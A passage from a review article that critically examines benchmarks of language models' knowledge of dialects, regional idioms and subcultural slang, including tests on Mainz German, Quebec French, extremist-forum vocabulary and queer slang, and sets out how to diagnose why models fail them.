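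The marking is a bigger worry, because Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models tested, also marked the definitions. A manual check of 50 answers it had rejected found no mistakes, but the sample is too small to rule out an error rate of around 6% among rejected answers. At that rate, the best score would be about 12%. The other test required answers to match the dictionary's spelling exactly, which is harsh for a dialect whose speakers call their city either *Meenz* or *Määnz*. The definition scores are therefore the better guide, and they are very low even after allowing for marking errors.

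Bui and colleagues tested no closed models, which might have done better. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) includes a similar test of Straattaal, a Dutch variety that mixes words from several languages. GPT-5.1 correctly defined 36% of the words, GPT-5-mini 25% and GEITje 7B, a model specialised in Dutch, 20%.

### Idioms from Quebec

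Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues tested 111 models on 4,633 Quebec expressions, taken from two dictionaries and a website, and on 4,938 expressions from France as a control. The models had to choose the definition of each expression from ten options. At p < .001, 73 models (65.77%) did worse on the Quebec expressions than on those from France, 10 (9.01%) did better, and 28 showed no significant difference.

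The table shows a few of the results. Guessing would give 10%.

| Model | Quebec | Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 80.7% | 99.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.5% | 85.7% |
| Chocolatine 2 14B | 11.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.7% | 53.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The best closed models get most of these expressions right, but they make far more mistakes on those from Quebec. GPT-5.1's error rate is nearly six times as high on the Quebec set, and Gemini 3 Pro's is more than twenty times as high.

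The choice of expressions may explain some of the gap. The main source for the metropolitan set was a book of the French people's 1,001 favourite expressions, which are likely to be better known than those in a general dictionary. Beauchemin and colleagues also plan to test how much harder the Quebec expressions are for people.

GPT-OSS 120B took both the Quebec and the Mainz tests. It knew about 63% of the Quebec expressions, after correcting for guessing, but could define only 4.9% of the Mainz words. The Quebec test involved choosing definitions, which is easier than writing them, as the Mainz test required. Quebec's newspapers and public institutions also produce a great deal of text, while the Mainz dialect is mostly spoken. The two scores don't show how much each difference matters.

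### Whether standard French misleads models

In Beauchemin and colleagues' test of Quebec idioms, 28 models (25%) scored below the random-guessing baseline, most of them by so little that they were probably guessing. Only nine scored below 9.1%, roughly the level below which bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation. They conclude that over 40% of the models did worse than random guessing on the idioms, and that training on standard French had actively misled them, but their results support neither claim well. Elsewhere in the paper the figure is 40 models, or 36%, and it includes any model that fell below a random baseline on either the idioms or a smaller set of 171 words.

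Eight of those nine also scored below 10% on the metropolitan expressions, so training on standard French is unlikely to explain their low scores. The answer format is a more likely cause. The instructions asked for the number of the right definition, counting from zero, so a model that counted from one would get the answer wrong even if it knew the idiom.

The results appear to include Aya Expanse 8B twice, under slightly different names. One entry scored 34% on the Quebec expressions and 67% on the metropolitan ones, while the other scored 9% and 0%. Random guessing should have produced about 490 correct answers on the metropolitan set, so the score of 0% must come from a problem with the procedure.

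GPT-OSS 20B is the exception among the nine, scoring 53.1% on metropolitan expressions and 6.7% on Quebec ones. That pattern fits a model being misled, but it comes from one model out of 111.

The evidence better supports the more modest claim that learning standard French doesn't teach a model the idioms of Quebec. None of the eight models specialised in French reached the top group, and one of them, Chocolatine 2, did little better than chance on the Quebec expressions despite scoring 72.1% on the metropolitan ones. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues found something similar within France. On 220 questions about regional French, the French-specialised models had no consistent advantage over multilingual models of the same size. They suggest that regional varieties are as scarce in French-focused training data as in multilingual data. Low exposure would explain both results even if nothing had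 misled the models.

The wrong options could still have affected the scores. GPT-4o-mini wrote nine for each expression, with instructions to make them believable, and GPT-4.1 replaced any that were too close to the correct meaning. For an expression that means to be furious, one of the wrong options that were kept was about cooking a dish of boar meat, apparently a literal reading of the words. An option like this could mislead a model that knows the standard meaning of each word but not the idiom, pushing its score below 10%, and it could mislead a Parisian in the same way.

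Model-written options can also make a test too easy, because the one definition written by a person may stand out. Beauchemin and colleagues warn that GPT models might be especially good at spotting it. GPT-4o-mini's score shows no obvious sign of this, since it was 73.9%, well below Claude Opus 4.1's. A tester could check by hiding the expression and seeing whether models still choose the right definition more than 10% of the time.

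### Tests of 2026 models

The most recent Quebec test includes newer closed models. Chaoui and Khoury (2026), in *QFrBLiMa*, showed models two sentences that differed in one term, such as *puzzle* and *casse-tête* for a jigsaw, and asked which was more typical of Quebec. They presented all 1,205 pairs in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if the model was right both times. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 76.2% and GPT-5.4 66.6%. Random guessing would give 25%.

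Showing each pair in both orders mattered because three small open models picked whichever sentence came first 82 to 92% of the time. They would have scored close to 50% with a single order, but they were right in both orders on fewer than 12% of the pairs.

The answers come from an official dictionary of terminology, and some are obscure. *Pomme de terre*, the ordinary French term for potato, counts as a Quebec term because it is also an uncommon name there for a wild berry. Many of the marks Claude lost on road safety were for crash cushion terms. Many people in Montreal might also fail these questions. Chaoui and Khoury acknowledge that the dictionary reflects institutional terminology, and nobody independently checked the sentences they wrote.

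*Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Saudi Arabic with 31 questions about everyday expressions. One expression literally means "blue the grocery and come" and is used to tell someone to dash to the shop and back. Native speakers supplied both the questions and the answers. Markers gave points for each part of a correct answer and deducted points for errors. Kimi K3 scored 53.1%, GPT-5.6 52.6%, Gemini 3.7 50.7% and Claude Opus 5 42.7%.

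These scores don't mean that the models knew half of the expressions. The researchers, who work at an AI data company called Perle, had revised or dropped any question that a model answered perfectly in a trial, and deductions could push an answer's score below zero. The order of the top three is also meaningless, because there were only 31 questions. Only 11% of the mistakes were inventions, while 37% were unclear or misleading without being false, for instance because they missed the tone of a phrase.

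### Recognising varieties of English

Oh and colleagues' main test covers American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English. The researchers used AI models to write conversations in American English and convert them into the other varieties, following rules that native linguists and other speakers had approved. In one Irish version, a user wants to organise "me hot press", meaning "my linen closet".

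Seventeen models then had to name the variety and, in a second task, choose the reply that suited it. The best model averaged about 70%. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest, recognised Canadian English only 33% of the time and called it American 31% of the time. Canadian spelling is mostly British but uses "-ize" endings, so "colour" and "organize" together point to Canada. Many Canadians might miss that clue, but no Canadians took the test for comparison.

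The second task is meant to measure how well a model produces each variety, but it asks the model to choose a suitable reply, which is much easier than writing one. It is also unclear how much dialect a good reply should contain. Native speakers of six varieties compared replies that used the full range of local grammar with replies limited to features that the annotators thought suitable for an assistant. They preferred the restrained replies 81% of the time and the fuller ones 4% of the time. A test that gave marks for every dialect feature, such as "youse", would favour the fuller replies.

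The test covers vocabulary, spelling and grammar but omits idioms, because they rarely have a direct equivalent in another variety. It therefore leaves out some of the dialect knowledge that is hardest to infer.

### Whether living speakers would pass

Only the Quebec grammar test compared models with speakers who had answered the same questions.

| Test | Source of the answers | What living speakers did |
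|---|---|---|
| Mainz words | 1966 dictionary | One was a co-author |
| Quebec idioms | Dictionaries and websites | Did not take the test |
| Quebec terms | Official terminology | Did not take the test |
| Saudi expressions | Native speakers | Wrote the questions and answers |
| Varieties of English | Rules for converting American English | Rated the rules and compared sample texts |
| Quebec grammar | Official language advice | Twelve answered every question |

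The twelve speakers in the grammar test were students. On average, 86% of them agreed with the majority answer, but only 70% did on sentences that end in a preposition. If all twelve had answered by coin toss, the average would have been 61%. So the students barely agreed on some points of grammar, although the official source gives an answer for them.

Reference works can also fall behind the way people speak. Oh and colleagues asked their annotators to rate how common certain grammatical features are today, then compared the ratings with those in eWAVE, a database that professional linguists compiled from 175 academic sources. The two matched for only 34% of the features. Irish annotators also objected that "thou", which an earlier system based on eWAVE had attributed to an Irish user, was archaic. Each variety had only a few annotators and the scale had four points, so some mismatch was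 inevitable, but 34% agreement is still low.

The Mainz dictionary is sixty years old, and Bui and colleagues report that the dialect has been losing its distinctive words. One entry is *Schwollescheer*, meaning members of a cavalry troop, a word people in Mainz have probably had little recent need for. If today's speakers don't know such words either, the models are not as far behind them as the scores suggest.

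The dictionary's age probably can't explain most of the failure, though. Llama 3.3 70B defined about 116 of the 1,851 words correctly. Even if today's speakers know only a third of the words, and all 116 are among them, the model defined only 19% of the words in current use correctly. That share would reach half only if speakers knew no more than about 230 of the words, or one in eight.

A tester could settle the question by asking thirty people of different ages to define 100 words picked at random from the dictionary. They would work separately and could answer "don't know". If they know about half the words on average, thirty people are more than enough for a consensus model. The model would show whether speakers share the dictionary's meaning of a word or now use another one, and how much more the older speakers know.

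If hardly anyone recognises a word, there is no consensus on its meaning, so the tester should report the model's score on such words separately. A model could get all of them wrong and still follow the conversation at a football match in Mainz, but they matter to people who want to preserve the dialect, as Bui and colleagues do.

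## What tests of slang and subcultural language found

Slang terms can appear, change meaning and go out of fashion within months, so a slang list from 1966 would be nearly useless for testing knowledge of current slang. A dictionary from that year can still serve as a rough answer key for the Mainz dialect.

Many slang terms are ordinary words with a second meaning. In Chinese, for example, "fish farming" can now mean keeping several romantic prospects at once (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026, *CNeo-Bench*). As with the Scots "messages", counting every use of such a term in the training data overstates how often a model has seen the slang meaning.

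In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied extremist forums whose members use coded language partly to exclude or mislead outsiders.

Tests of slang tend to mix four abilities: noticing that a term is in-group language, defining it, knowing who uses it, and using it as a member would. A parent may notice that a teenager's word is slang without knowing what it means, or may know what it means but still use it in a way that sounds wrong to the teenager.

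### Noticing an in-group term

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Toward Informal Language Processing*. They paid online workers to mark the slang in 25,000 subtitle sentences from 100 films, half American and half British. GPT-4 scored 84.4% at deciding whether a sentence contained slang and 64.1% at picking out the slang itself. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. After training on the task, RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, matched GPT-4 at judging sentences and beat it at picking out the slang.

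The test used unusually clear sentences because the researchers left out 5,232 doubtful cases. Three workers read each candidate sentence. At least one of them marked slang in 7,488 sentences, but all three agreed on only 412. The researchers kept slang sentences if at least two workers agreed on the term, and slang-free sentences only if all three agreed.

Models also detected British slang more often than American slang, even though they gave the British terms lower probabilities. Sun and colleagues suggest that models treat rarity as a sign of slang, which would mean that a model can detect a term because it is unfamiliar.

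De Kock and colleagues used 19.4 million posts from Incels, a misogynistic forum, and Stormfront, a white supremacist one. A program picked out 3,050 words that seemed characteristic of each forum. For each forum, one doctoral researcher who studies such groups then judged whether someone who used a word elsewhere would be more likely to belong to the community. They accepted 1,401 words for Incels and 399 for Stormfront.

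This is a low bar, because a word passes if it raises the odds of membership at all, and the experts were instructed to include borderline cases. Many of the accepted words may therefore be much weaker evidence of membership than a good shibboleth question.

Seven open models, mostly from 2024, judged the same words. Llama 3.3 70B did best, with F1 scores of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. But a model that accepted every word would have scored 63% on Incels and 23% on Stormfront, so the Stormfront result is more impressive. Many Incels terms also share a few parts, which makes new ones easy to spot. Without these 570 terms, the best score on Incels fell to 71.0%.

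Longer instructions, which named the forum and gave examples of what to include, raised the best scores by about ten points. Sample posts didn't reliably help, because they made most models accept more words both correctly and incorrectly.

Zhao and colleagues tested models on 850 ordinary Chinese words that have gained a new meaning. They showed models four sentences containing the same word and asked which one used the new meaning. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 96.5% of the time but could define only 54.9% of the words. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, chose correctly 91.0% of the time and could define 19.3%. The other three sentences all used the ordinary meaning, so a model could succeed by finding the odd one out, without knowing the new meaning.

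*Community-Specific Slang and Entity Detection via Semantic Shift in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes training a language model further on one community's text, then looking for words that the model now represents differently. The method found words for gamers and other groups that looked distinctive, but its F1 scores were poor. The gaming model also did reasonably well on sentences about World of Warcraft, a single game, so related subcultures probably share some of their language.

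### Defining it

Llama 3.3 also defined 300 in-group terms from each forum, and experts marked the definitions without knowing which prompt had produced them. When the prompt included only the term and a note that it was in-group language, 44.7% of the Incels definitions were correct. Adding the forum's name and ten sample posts raised this to 90.3%. For Stormfront, the figure with ten posts was only 73.5%. De Kock and colleagues think this is because Stormfront's members rely more on acronyms and symbols, which are hard to work out from context.

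The 44.7% is the better estimate of what the model learned in training. The 90.3% includes meanings it worked out from the posts, so the difference between the two isn't evidence of access failures. Posts can also mislead a model. One term was an ordinary word that the forum also uses for a transphobic joke, but all ten sample posts happened to use it literally.

Context made a similar difference in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026), which tested models on queer slang. The researchers checked 50 definitions by hand for each model and prompt.

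| Model | Term alone | Told it was queer slang and shown a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% correct | 100% correct |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64% correct | 90% correct |

Many of the errors without context came from words with a common everyday meaning, such as "bear". A user who asks about such a word without mentioning slang may well want the everyday meaning, so these errors don't necessarily show that the model didn't know the slang one. An automatic measure of similarity to the reference definitions reflected little of the improvement, rising only from .85 to .86 for Claude across the full test.

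Context helped less when Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content*, asked models to define 1,127 Chinese buzzwords. GPT-4o's average accuracy score rose from 2.05 out of 5 without any posts to 2.50 with them, although there were about 31 posts per word. Many posts contain little information, such as one that just asks what the buzzword means. The researchers also report much lower scores on "unseen" words, but they counted a word as unseen if the model couldn't define it without help, so some of those words may simply be harder.

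Testers can invent slang so that a model can't rely on having memorised it. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) describes putting fake slang into tweets about opioids to test whether models could recognise the subject from context. This measures how well a model handles new slang, but not whether it knows a community's real terms.

Further training may also help, but the evidence from the extremist forums is indirect. De Kock and colleagues trained XLM-T, a small model for classifying text, on about nine million posts from each forum. This raised its F1 score by up to 5.2 percentage points on the task of rating how radical a post was. Training on one forum often helped even with posts from unrelated ideologies, so the model may have learned a general style as well as particular terms. The researchers didn't test whether it could define more terms after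 the training.

### Knowing who uses it

Sun and colleagues asked models whether a sentence came from the United States or Britain, and which decade it came from. GPT-4 did consistently better than earlier models without extra training. To check whether the models relied on slang, the researchers hid the slang term in some sentences and a random word in others. Hiding the slang term reduced GPT-3's accuracy far more than hiding a random word, which suggests that GPT-3 had linked slang terms with the people who use them. The effect was weaker in newer GPT models.

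A country or a decade is much broader than a community, though. A model could recognise a term as British without knowing whether football fans or drag performers use it. *CIBuzzBench* (2026) mentions an earlier test that asked models where Chinese memes came from, but a meme's origin doesn't show who uses it now, since a joke that began among gamers may now be in general use.

Denitto and Savoldi didn't score this ability separately, but their manual check suggests that models can fail to show it in otherwise good definitions. Some answers left out a term's link to particular Black or Latinx queer communities, or the harm it could cause when outsiders used it.

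In the queer slang test, 612 of the 1,024 sentences contain terms that queer communities share with other groups, such as speakers of African American English or online fandoms. A fair question about who uses "slay" would therefore need more than one correct answer.

### Using it as a member would

*How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compared more than 58,000 slang usages generated by GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B with entries in an online slang dictionary. The models invented new words far more often than they gave old words new meanings, while people did both about equally often. GPT-4o's slang was also more cheerful. Its definitions often concerned energy, excitement and laughter, while people's were more often about sex and money. Training models to avoid offence may explain this difference. The study measured how models generate slang in general, not whether they use a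 particular group's slang correctly.

Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing use by describing a situation and asking models which of four stock phrases fitted it. Kimi K2.5 was right 75.4% of the time and GPT-5.1 68.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The test didn't measure whether models can tell when to use a phrase at all, which a member of the group would also have to decide.

*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) had four copies of a model play members of an online community in which a real Korean word had emerged. After the copies had talked for twelve rounds, the researchers asked each one whether a name for the subject had caught on. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the group reproduced the human word in 47.4% of sessions. The model had been unable to define these words when given them alone, but it may still have read them in training, so this doesn't prove that it invented them independently.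 The test also covered only 25 words, and the researchers reminded the models of the ways to form Korean words, which encouraged them to coin one.

None of these tests had members judge whether a model's messages sounded right. Such judgments would depend on how often the model uses in-group terms as well as whether it uses them correctly. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026) estimates that newcomers used less in-group language than long-time users in seven of nine Reddit communities. A model that put three in-group terms into every sentence would probably not sound like a newcomer or a long-time user.

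The table shows which abilities the main tests measured.

| Test | Noticing | Defining | Knowing who uses it | Using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film subtitles, 2024 | Yes | No | Country and decade only | No |
| Extremist forums, 2025 | Yes | Llama 3.3 only | No | No |
| Queer slang, 2026 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chinese expressions, 2026 | New meanings of old words | Yes | No | Choosing a phrase |
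| Korean new words, 2026 | No | Yes | No | Choosing and inventing words |

*Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026) points out that multiple-choice questions are also unlike the way people use AI to learn slang. Someone about to use a new term in a group chat needs to know how it will come across, and a correct definition may not be enough.

### What the answer keys record

Urban Dictionary, where anyone can define a word, records what contributors think a term means or what they find funny. Denitto and Savoldi searched 185,795 of its entries for queer terms and found 3,184 sentences containing them. They discarded 58% of the sentences because the term had a different meaning in them, and another 10% because the content was harmful or vulgar. The site also has no reliable information about who wrote its entries, which is a serious gap for reclaimed words because they can be affectionate from a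 group member but insulting from an outsider.

Professional lexicographers are more careful but may deliberately leave out in-group language. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 1,785 new Korean words that experts had found in newspapers. The experts excluded expressions specific to one group, which is reasonable for a general dictionary but removes the terms most needed to test subcultural knowledge.

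Academic experts, such as the two who judged the forum vocabulary, record what looks distinctive to someone who studies a group, and members might have judged the words differently. Each expert agreed well with one of the paper's authors in a trial of 50 words, but then worked alone.

Wikis and glossaries written by members are closer to a community's view. About 29% of the Chinese expressions came from Moegirlpedia, a wiki for fans of anime, comics and games. Zhao and colleagues dropped expressions that appeared in fewer than five posts on a large social network, so the rarest terms are missing. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) describes a method that treats Reddit communities' glossaries as authoritative. But a glossary records what some members chose to explain to newcomers, and may leave out jokes that an explanation would spoil.

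These tests didn't give the same terms to both experts and a sample of active members, so they don't show how often the two groups would disagree. A tester could have a dozen members each define the terms independently, estimate the consensus answers, and compare them with the expert's. This won't work if members want to mislead outsiders, because they could agree on a false story. For such a group, messages that members wrote to each other are better evidence than their answers to a researcher.

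### How fast a key expires

An answer key can become outdated because members of a subculture change what a term means or stop using it. Shibboleth questions also become less useful for identifying insiders as outsiders learn the answers.

Kim and colleagues studied how models handle new words. They dated 4,271 new Korean words and compared each date with the models' training cutoffs, the dates when their training data ends. The table shows how often models gave a fully correct definition.

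| Model and cutoff | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after it | Later words, with one example sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (September 2024) | 51.2% | 21.2% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (January 2025) | 64.9% | 25.8% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (January 2026) | 40.8% | 11.2% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (February 2026) | 57.5% | 19.5% | 41.5% |

The last two columns don't rank the models fairly, because the set of later words was different for each model. Only 237 words date from 2025 or 2026, so the newest models' scores are based on few examples.

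Models can know little even about words that were in use before their training cutoff. In a comparison of five models, each could define only 13 to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. One likely reason is that people hadn't yet written much about those words. Any model will therefore score poorly on a test made only of the latest slang, while a test of older terms may include words the group no longer uses.

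The study measures how models fall behind new words. It doesn't measure how quickly old answers become wrong, and it leaves out new meanings of existing words because they are hard to date. The dates of first uses are also uncertain. For words of obscure origin, searching dated texts changed the dates taken from reference works by 4.5 years on average.

The forum key probably favours long-lasting terms, because De Kock and colleagues wanted stable vocabulary and chose words using yearly samples from 2018 to 2024. They didn't study how the vocabulary changed. A key's sources can also disappear. Library.LGBT's online lexicon, which supplied 26 of the 118 terms in the queer slang test, had closed by July 2026, although archived copies remain.

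To measure how quickly an answer key goes out of date, a tester could ask members about the same 50 terms again after six months. If the consensus had changed for ten of them, a fifth of the key would be out of date. If a fifth of the remaining answers expired every six months, half the key would be out of date after about 19 months. The tester should date every answer and recheck the key before using it on a new model. Otherwise, a model could lose marks for giving a term's current meaning.

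## What a wrong answer reveals about the model

A model that is marked wrong for saying people on Benbecula call Poll na Crann "Seaweed Bay" may still have read the nickname. The answer key may be out of date, or the model may give the right name when asked another way. The table lists five possible causes in the order a tester should rule them out, because an earlier cause can look just like a later one. For example, a mistake in the key looks like missing knowledge until a resident reads the question.

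| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or marking | Ask members the failed questions again, and have people re-mark a sample of answers | Members reject the key's answer, or people disagree with the automatic marks |
| Access failure | Ask in other words and languages, name the community, and allow time to reason | The model improves more than outsiders given the same help |
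| Missing knowledge | Add up the results of those attempts and count relevant documents | The model stays at guessing level, and few documents state the fact |
| Standard answer displacing the local one | Compare the wrong answers with what the majority group would say | The model gives the standard answer more often than chance or outsiders' guesses would explain |
| Flattening | Collect many answers and compare their variety with members' | The model's answers vary less than members' do |

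### Faulty questions and marking

Large benchmarks usually contain some bad questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 5.3% of 69,168 benchmark questions. The share removed ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across benchmarks, and the most common fault was a wrong answer in the key.

A few mistakes in the answer key can account for many of a strong model's errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions, and a model is marked wrong on all five. If it gets 90% of the other 95 right, it makes about 9.5 real errors, so about a third of its apparent errors come from the key. For a model that gets 40% of those 95 right, the share is about 8%. It makes sense to start by rechecking the questions that the best models fail.

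*Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that some cultural benchmarks treated stereotypes about particular populations as correct answers, so a model could lose marks for answering accurately.

Unclear questions also make it harder to tell what a model knows. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested models on Korean questions about pictures, then repeated the test with more explicit wording. Gaps in cultural knowledge accounted for 12.7% of the errors on the original questions and 19.0% on the explicit ones, probably because clearer wording removed other kinds of error. Some models still mistook orange bags beside a rural road for safety markers or wasp traps, though Korean drivers know they are sandbags for snowy weather.

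The same study used four AI models from OpenAI and Google as judges, and their marks correlated at .86 to .90. This shows that the judges largely agreed with each other, but not that their marks were right. Someone who knows the community should check a sample of both the accepted and the rejected answers.

A tester who wants to know which kinds of question a model fails also needs reliable labels. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a GPT model gave the label "regional" to 44 of 114 questions that most human annotators had called "cultural".

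### Access failure

The easiest way to check for an access failure is to name the place in the question. In an example from *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, by Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. When the question also mentions Japan, it answers "green", the usual colour there.

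The researchers tested seven models on questions with two options, one American and one from another country. They compared questions in the local language with English questions that began with a phrase such as "I live in Turkey". Models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher on the English questions with the phrase. The gap averaged 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish or currency, closed much of the gap.

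Some of this gap reflects information missing from the question rather than hidden knowledge. If a question asks for a likely name or city "here", the phrase "I live in Turkey" supplies the missing country. For Gemma 2 9B, naming the country raised the share of local answers from 43% to 100% on questions about cities, but only from 75% to 86% on CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge. The CulturalBench increase is the better guide to access failure.

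Newer models make a similar mistake with units of measurement. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) showed models conversations with clues to the user's country, such as the name of a French shop, then asked for a temperature, distance or price from a picture. With two clues, the models identified the country almost perfectly but still often used the wrong units. Telling them to work out the user's background first closed most of this gap in the larger models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These models evidently knew which units each country used but had not applied that knowledge.

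Giving leading models time to reason also helped in the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues, cutting recall failures by more than half, to 11–12% of the facts.

Hints and repeated attempts can produce right answers even from a model that knows nothing. If a model guesses at random among four options, it has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. The tester should therefore require a correct answer in most attempts. The tester should also give the same hints to people on South Uist. If a hint about rotting seaweed helps them as much as it helps the model, it has probably given the answer away.

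### Whether to ask in English or the local language

Many people on Benbecula speak Gaelic as well as English, so the tester has to choose which language to use. The largest study of this choice, *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026), tested 79 models in 13 locales, each with its own language. It used 2,058 general questions for each language, which need no local knowledge, and 6,093 local questions in total, from 73 for Japanese to 1,000 each for Chinese, Hindi and Korean. The models answered every question in both English and the local language.

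The researchers estimated ability with the Rasch model, a standard tool in mental testing:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. A question has the same difficulty in both languages, but a model has a separate ability for each combination of language and question type.

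Zhang and colleagues subtracted each model's ability in English from its ability in the local language, so a negative gap means English works better. They then subtracted the gap on general questions from the gap on local ones. The general gap shows how well the model handles the language, so the remaining difference should show whether the local language makes local knowledge easier for the model to recall.

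The table groups the languages by the amount of digital data available in them, from least to most.

| Languages | Gap on general questions | Gap on local questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −.27 | +.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −.95 | −.26 | +.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −.76 | −.07 | +.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −.54 | +.22 | +.77 |

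On general questions, models did better in English than in the local language. The average gap was −.79, enough to reduce a 70% chance of a correct answer to 51%. On local questions, this advantage nearly disappeared, with an average gap of only about −.04 across the 13 languages. Models did better in Chinese (+.48) and French (+.42) than in English, but in most other languages they did about the same or worse. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly did better in the local language. The difference in the last column was positive for 98% of model-language combinations.

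A model asked in Telugu about Telugu culture may recall the facts more easily but misunderstand more of the questions. Raw accuracy combines these two effects, so if they cancel out, the choice of language seems to make no difference.

Accuracy gaps are also hard to compare between easy and hard questions. A 0.5 drop in ability lowers accuracy from 50% to 38% on one set of questions but only from 90% to 85% on an easier set. Within a single set, though, the ability estimates add little to raw accuracy, since the two correlated at .996.

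### Why the local-language advantage may be smaller

The study's design probably exaggerates the advantage of the local language. The general questions were originally in English and the local ones in the local language. If translation makes questions harder, or if the models saw some of the originals in training, models will score better in English on the general questions and better in the local language on the local ones. Either effect would make the difference positive even if models could recall local knowledge equally well in both languages. Native speakers checked the English translations of the local questions, and the researchers kept only the good ones, but even a faithful translation can spell a familiar name in an unfamiliar way.

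Lucky guesses are another problem, because the Rasch model doesn't allow for them. Suppose a model knows 60% of the general answers in English and 40% in the local language. On harder local questions, the same loss of ability would take it from 20% in English to 10% in the local language. If it guessed among four options whenever it didn't know the answer, it would score 70% and 55% on the general questions, and 40% and 32.5% on the local ones. The estimated gaps would be −.65 and −.33, so the method would show a local-language advantage of .32 that doesn't exist.

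Models did better in Chinese and French than in English on local questions. Guessing can't explain this, because it can shrink a gap but not reverse it. Translating the questions could have caused the difference. A tester working in Gaelic and English could avoid that problem by writing half of each type of question in Gaelic and half in English, then translating each into the other language.

The result may also depend on using multiple-choice questions. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had seven models write short texts in 13 languages and found that the models tended to show more cultural awareness in English. One measure was how specific the details were, such as naming Kung Pao chicken instead of a stir-fry. That is different from getting facts right, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

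### Moving knowledge between languages

If a model knows something in only one language, training may help it use that knowledge in another. Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*. The model answered each question several times in English and in a local language. The researchers treated the language with the more consistent answers as the stronger one, and translated its most typical answer to train the model in the other language.

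After this training, the model's average score in English on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge in 16 regions, rose from 53.6% to 58.9%. The model supplied all the training answers itself, so this is fairly good evidence that it already had some of the knowledge. But training on answers chosen at random, rather than for consistency, still raised the score to 55.9%, so part of the gain came from the training format. Scores also rose for the United States and Britain, where there was no second language to draw on.

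The average score in local languages barely changed, from 45.7% to 45.9%, and scores fell in several languages with little training data, including Amharic, which dropped from 4.2% to 1.7%. The method also treats consistency as a sign of knowledge, so a model that keeps giving the same invented nickname would train itself to repeat it.

### Missing knowledge and standard answers

If a model still fails after every reasonable form of help, it most likely lacks the knowledge. A low count of relevant documents makes this even more likely. The models' very low scores on Mainz dialect words fit this explanation but don't prove it.

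A model can also answer wrongly with something from a better-known group. *MSQA* (2026), a test written by native speakers of several languages, lists cases in which models replaced a local cultural symbol with a globally familiar one. All the leading models in the Korean picture test mistook a Korean folding phone for one made by a global brand such as Sony or Nokia.

To check for this, the tester can label the wrong options in advance, as *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* did. One option could be the standard answer, one the answer from a neighbouring island, and one an invention. If a model makes 24 errors and picks the standard answer in 16 of them, that is twice as many as an even spread would give. A result like this would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The tester should also see which wrong options human outsiders choose, since the standard answer may just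 be the most believable.

A model that doesn't know the local answer may guess the standard one, so a standard answer alone doesn't show that it displaced a local answer the model knew. A follow-up question such as "What else do people call this beach?" can help. If the model then gives the nickname, it knew the nickname but preferred the standard name. In the Quebec idiom test, only one of 111 models clearly fitted the theory that standard French had misled it.

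In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) looked for displacement in mythology by asking 18 open models to name the figures who fill 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, in ten traditions. When the models chose from a list, 49% of their errors about Roman figures were the Greek equivalent, whereas about 11% would have been if the errors had been evenly spread. This is clear evidence of displacement, but Greek and Roman gods are unusually easy to confuse.

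Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that models generally replace less familiar names with ones from dominant traditions, but their results don't fit this well. When a model got a name wrong under all five wordings of a question, its answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. If one famous name had displaced the right one, the model should have repeated it much more often.

### Flattening

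A single answer can't reveal flattening, so researchers compare large sets of answers. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from 3,200 people with answers from four models run in 2023. People from 16 American identity groups answered for themselves, while other people and the models answered as if they belonged to those groups.

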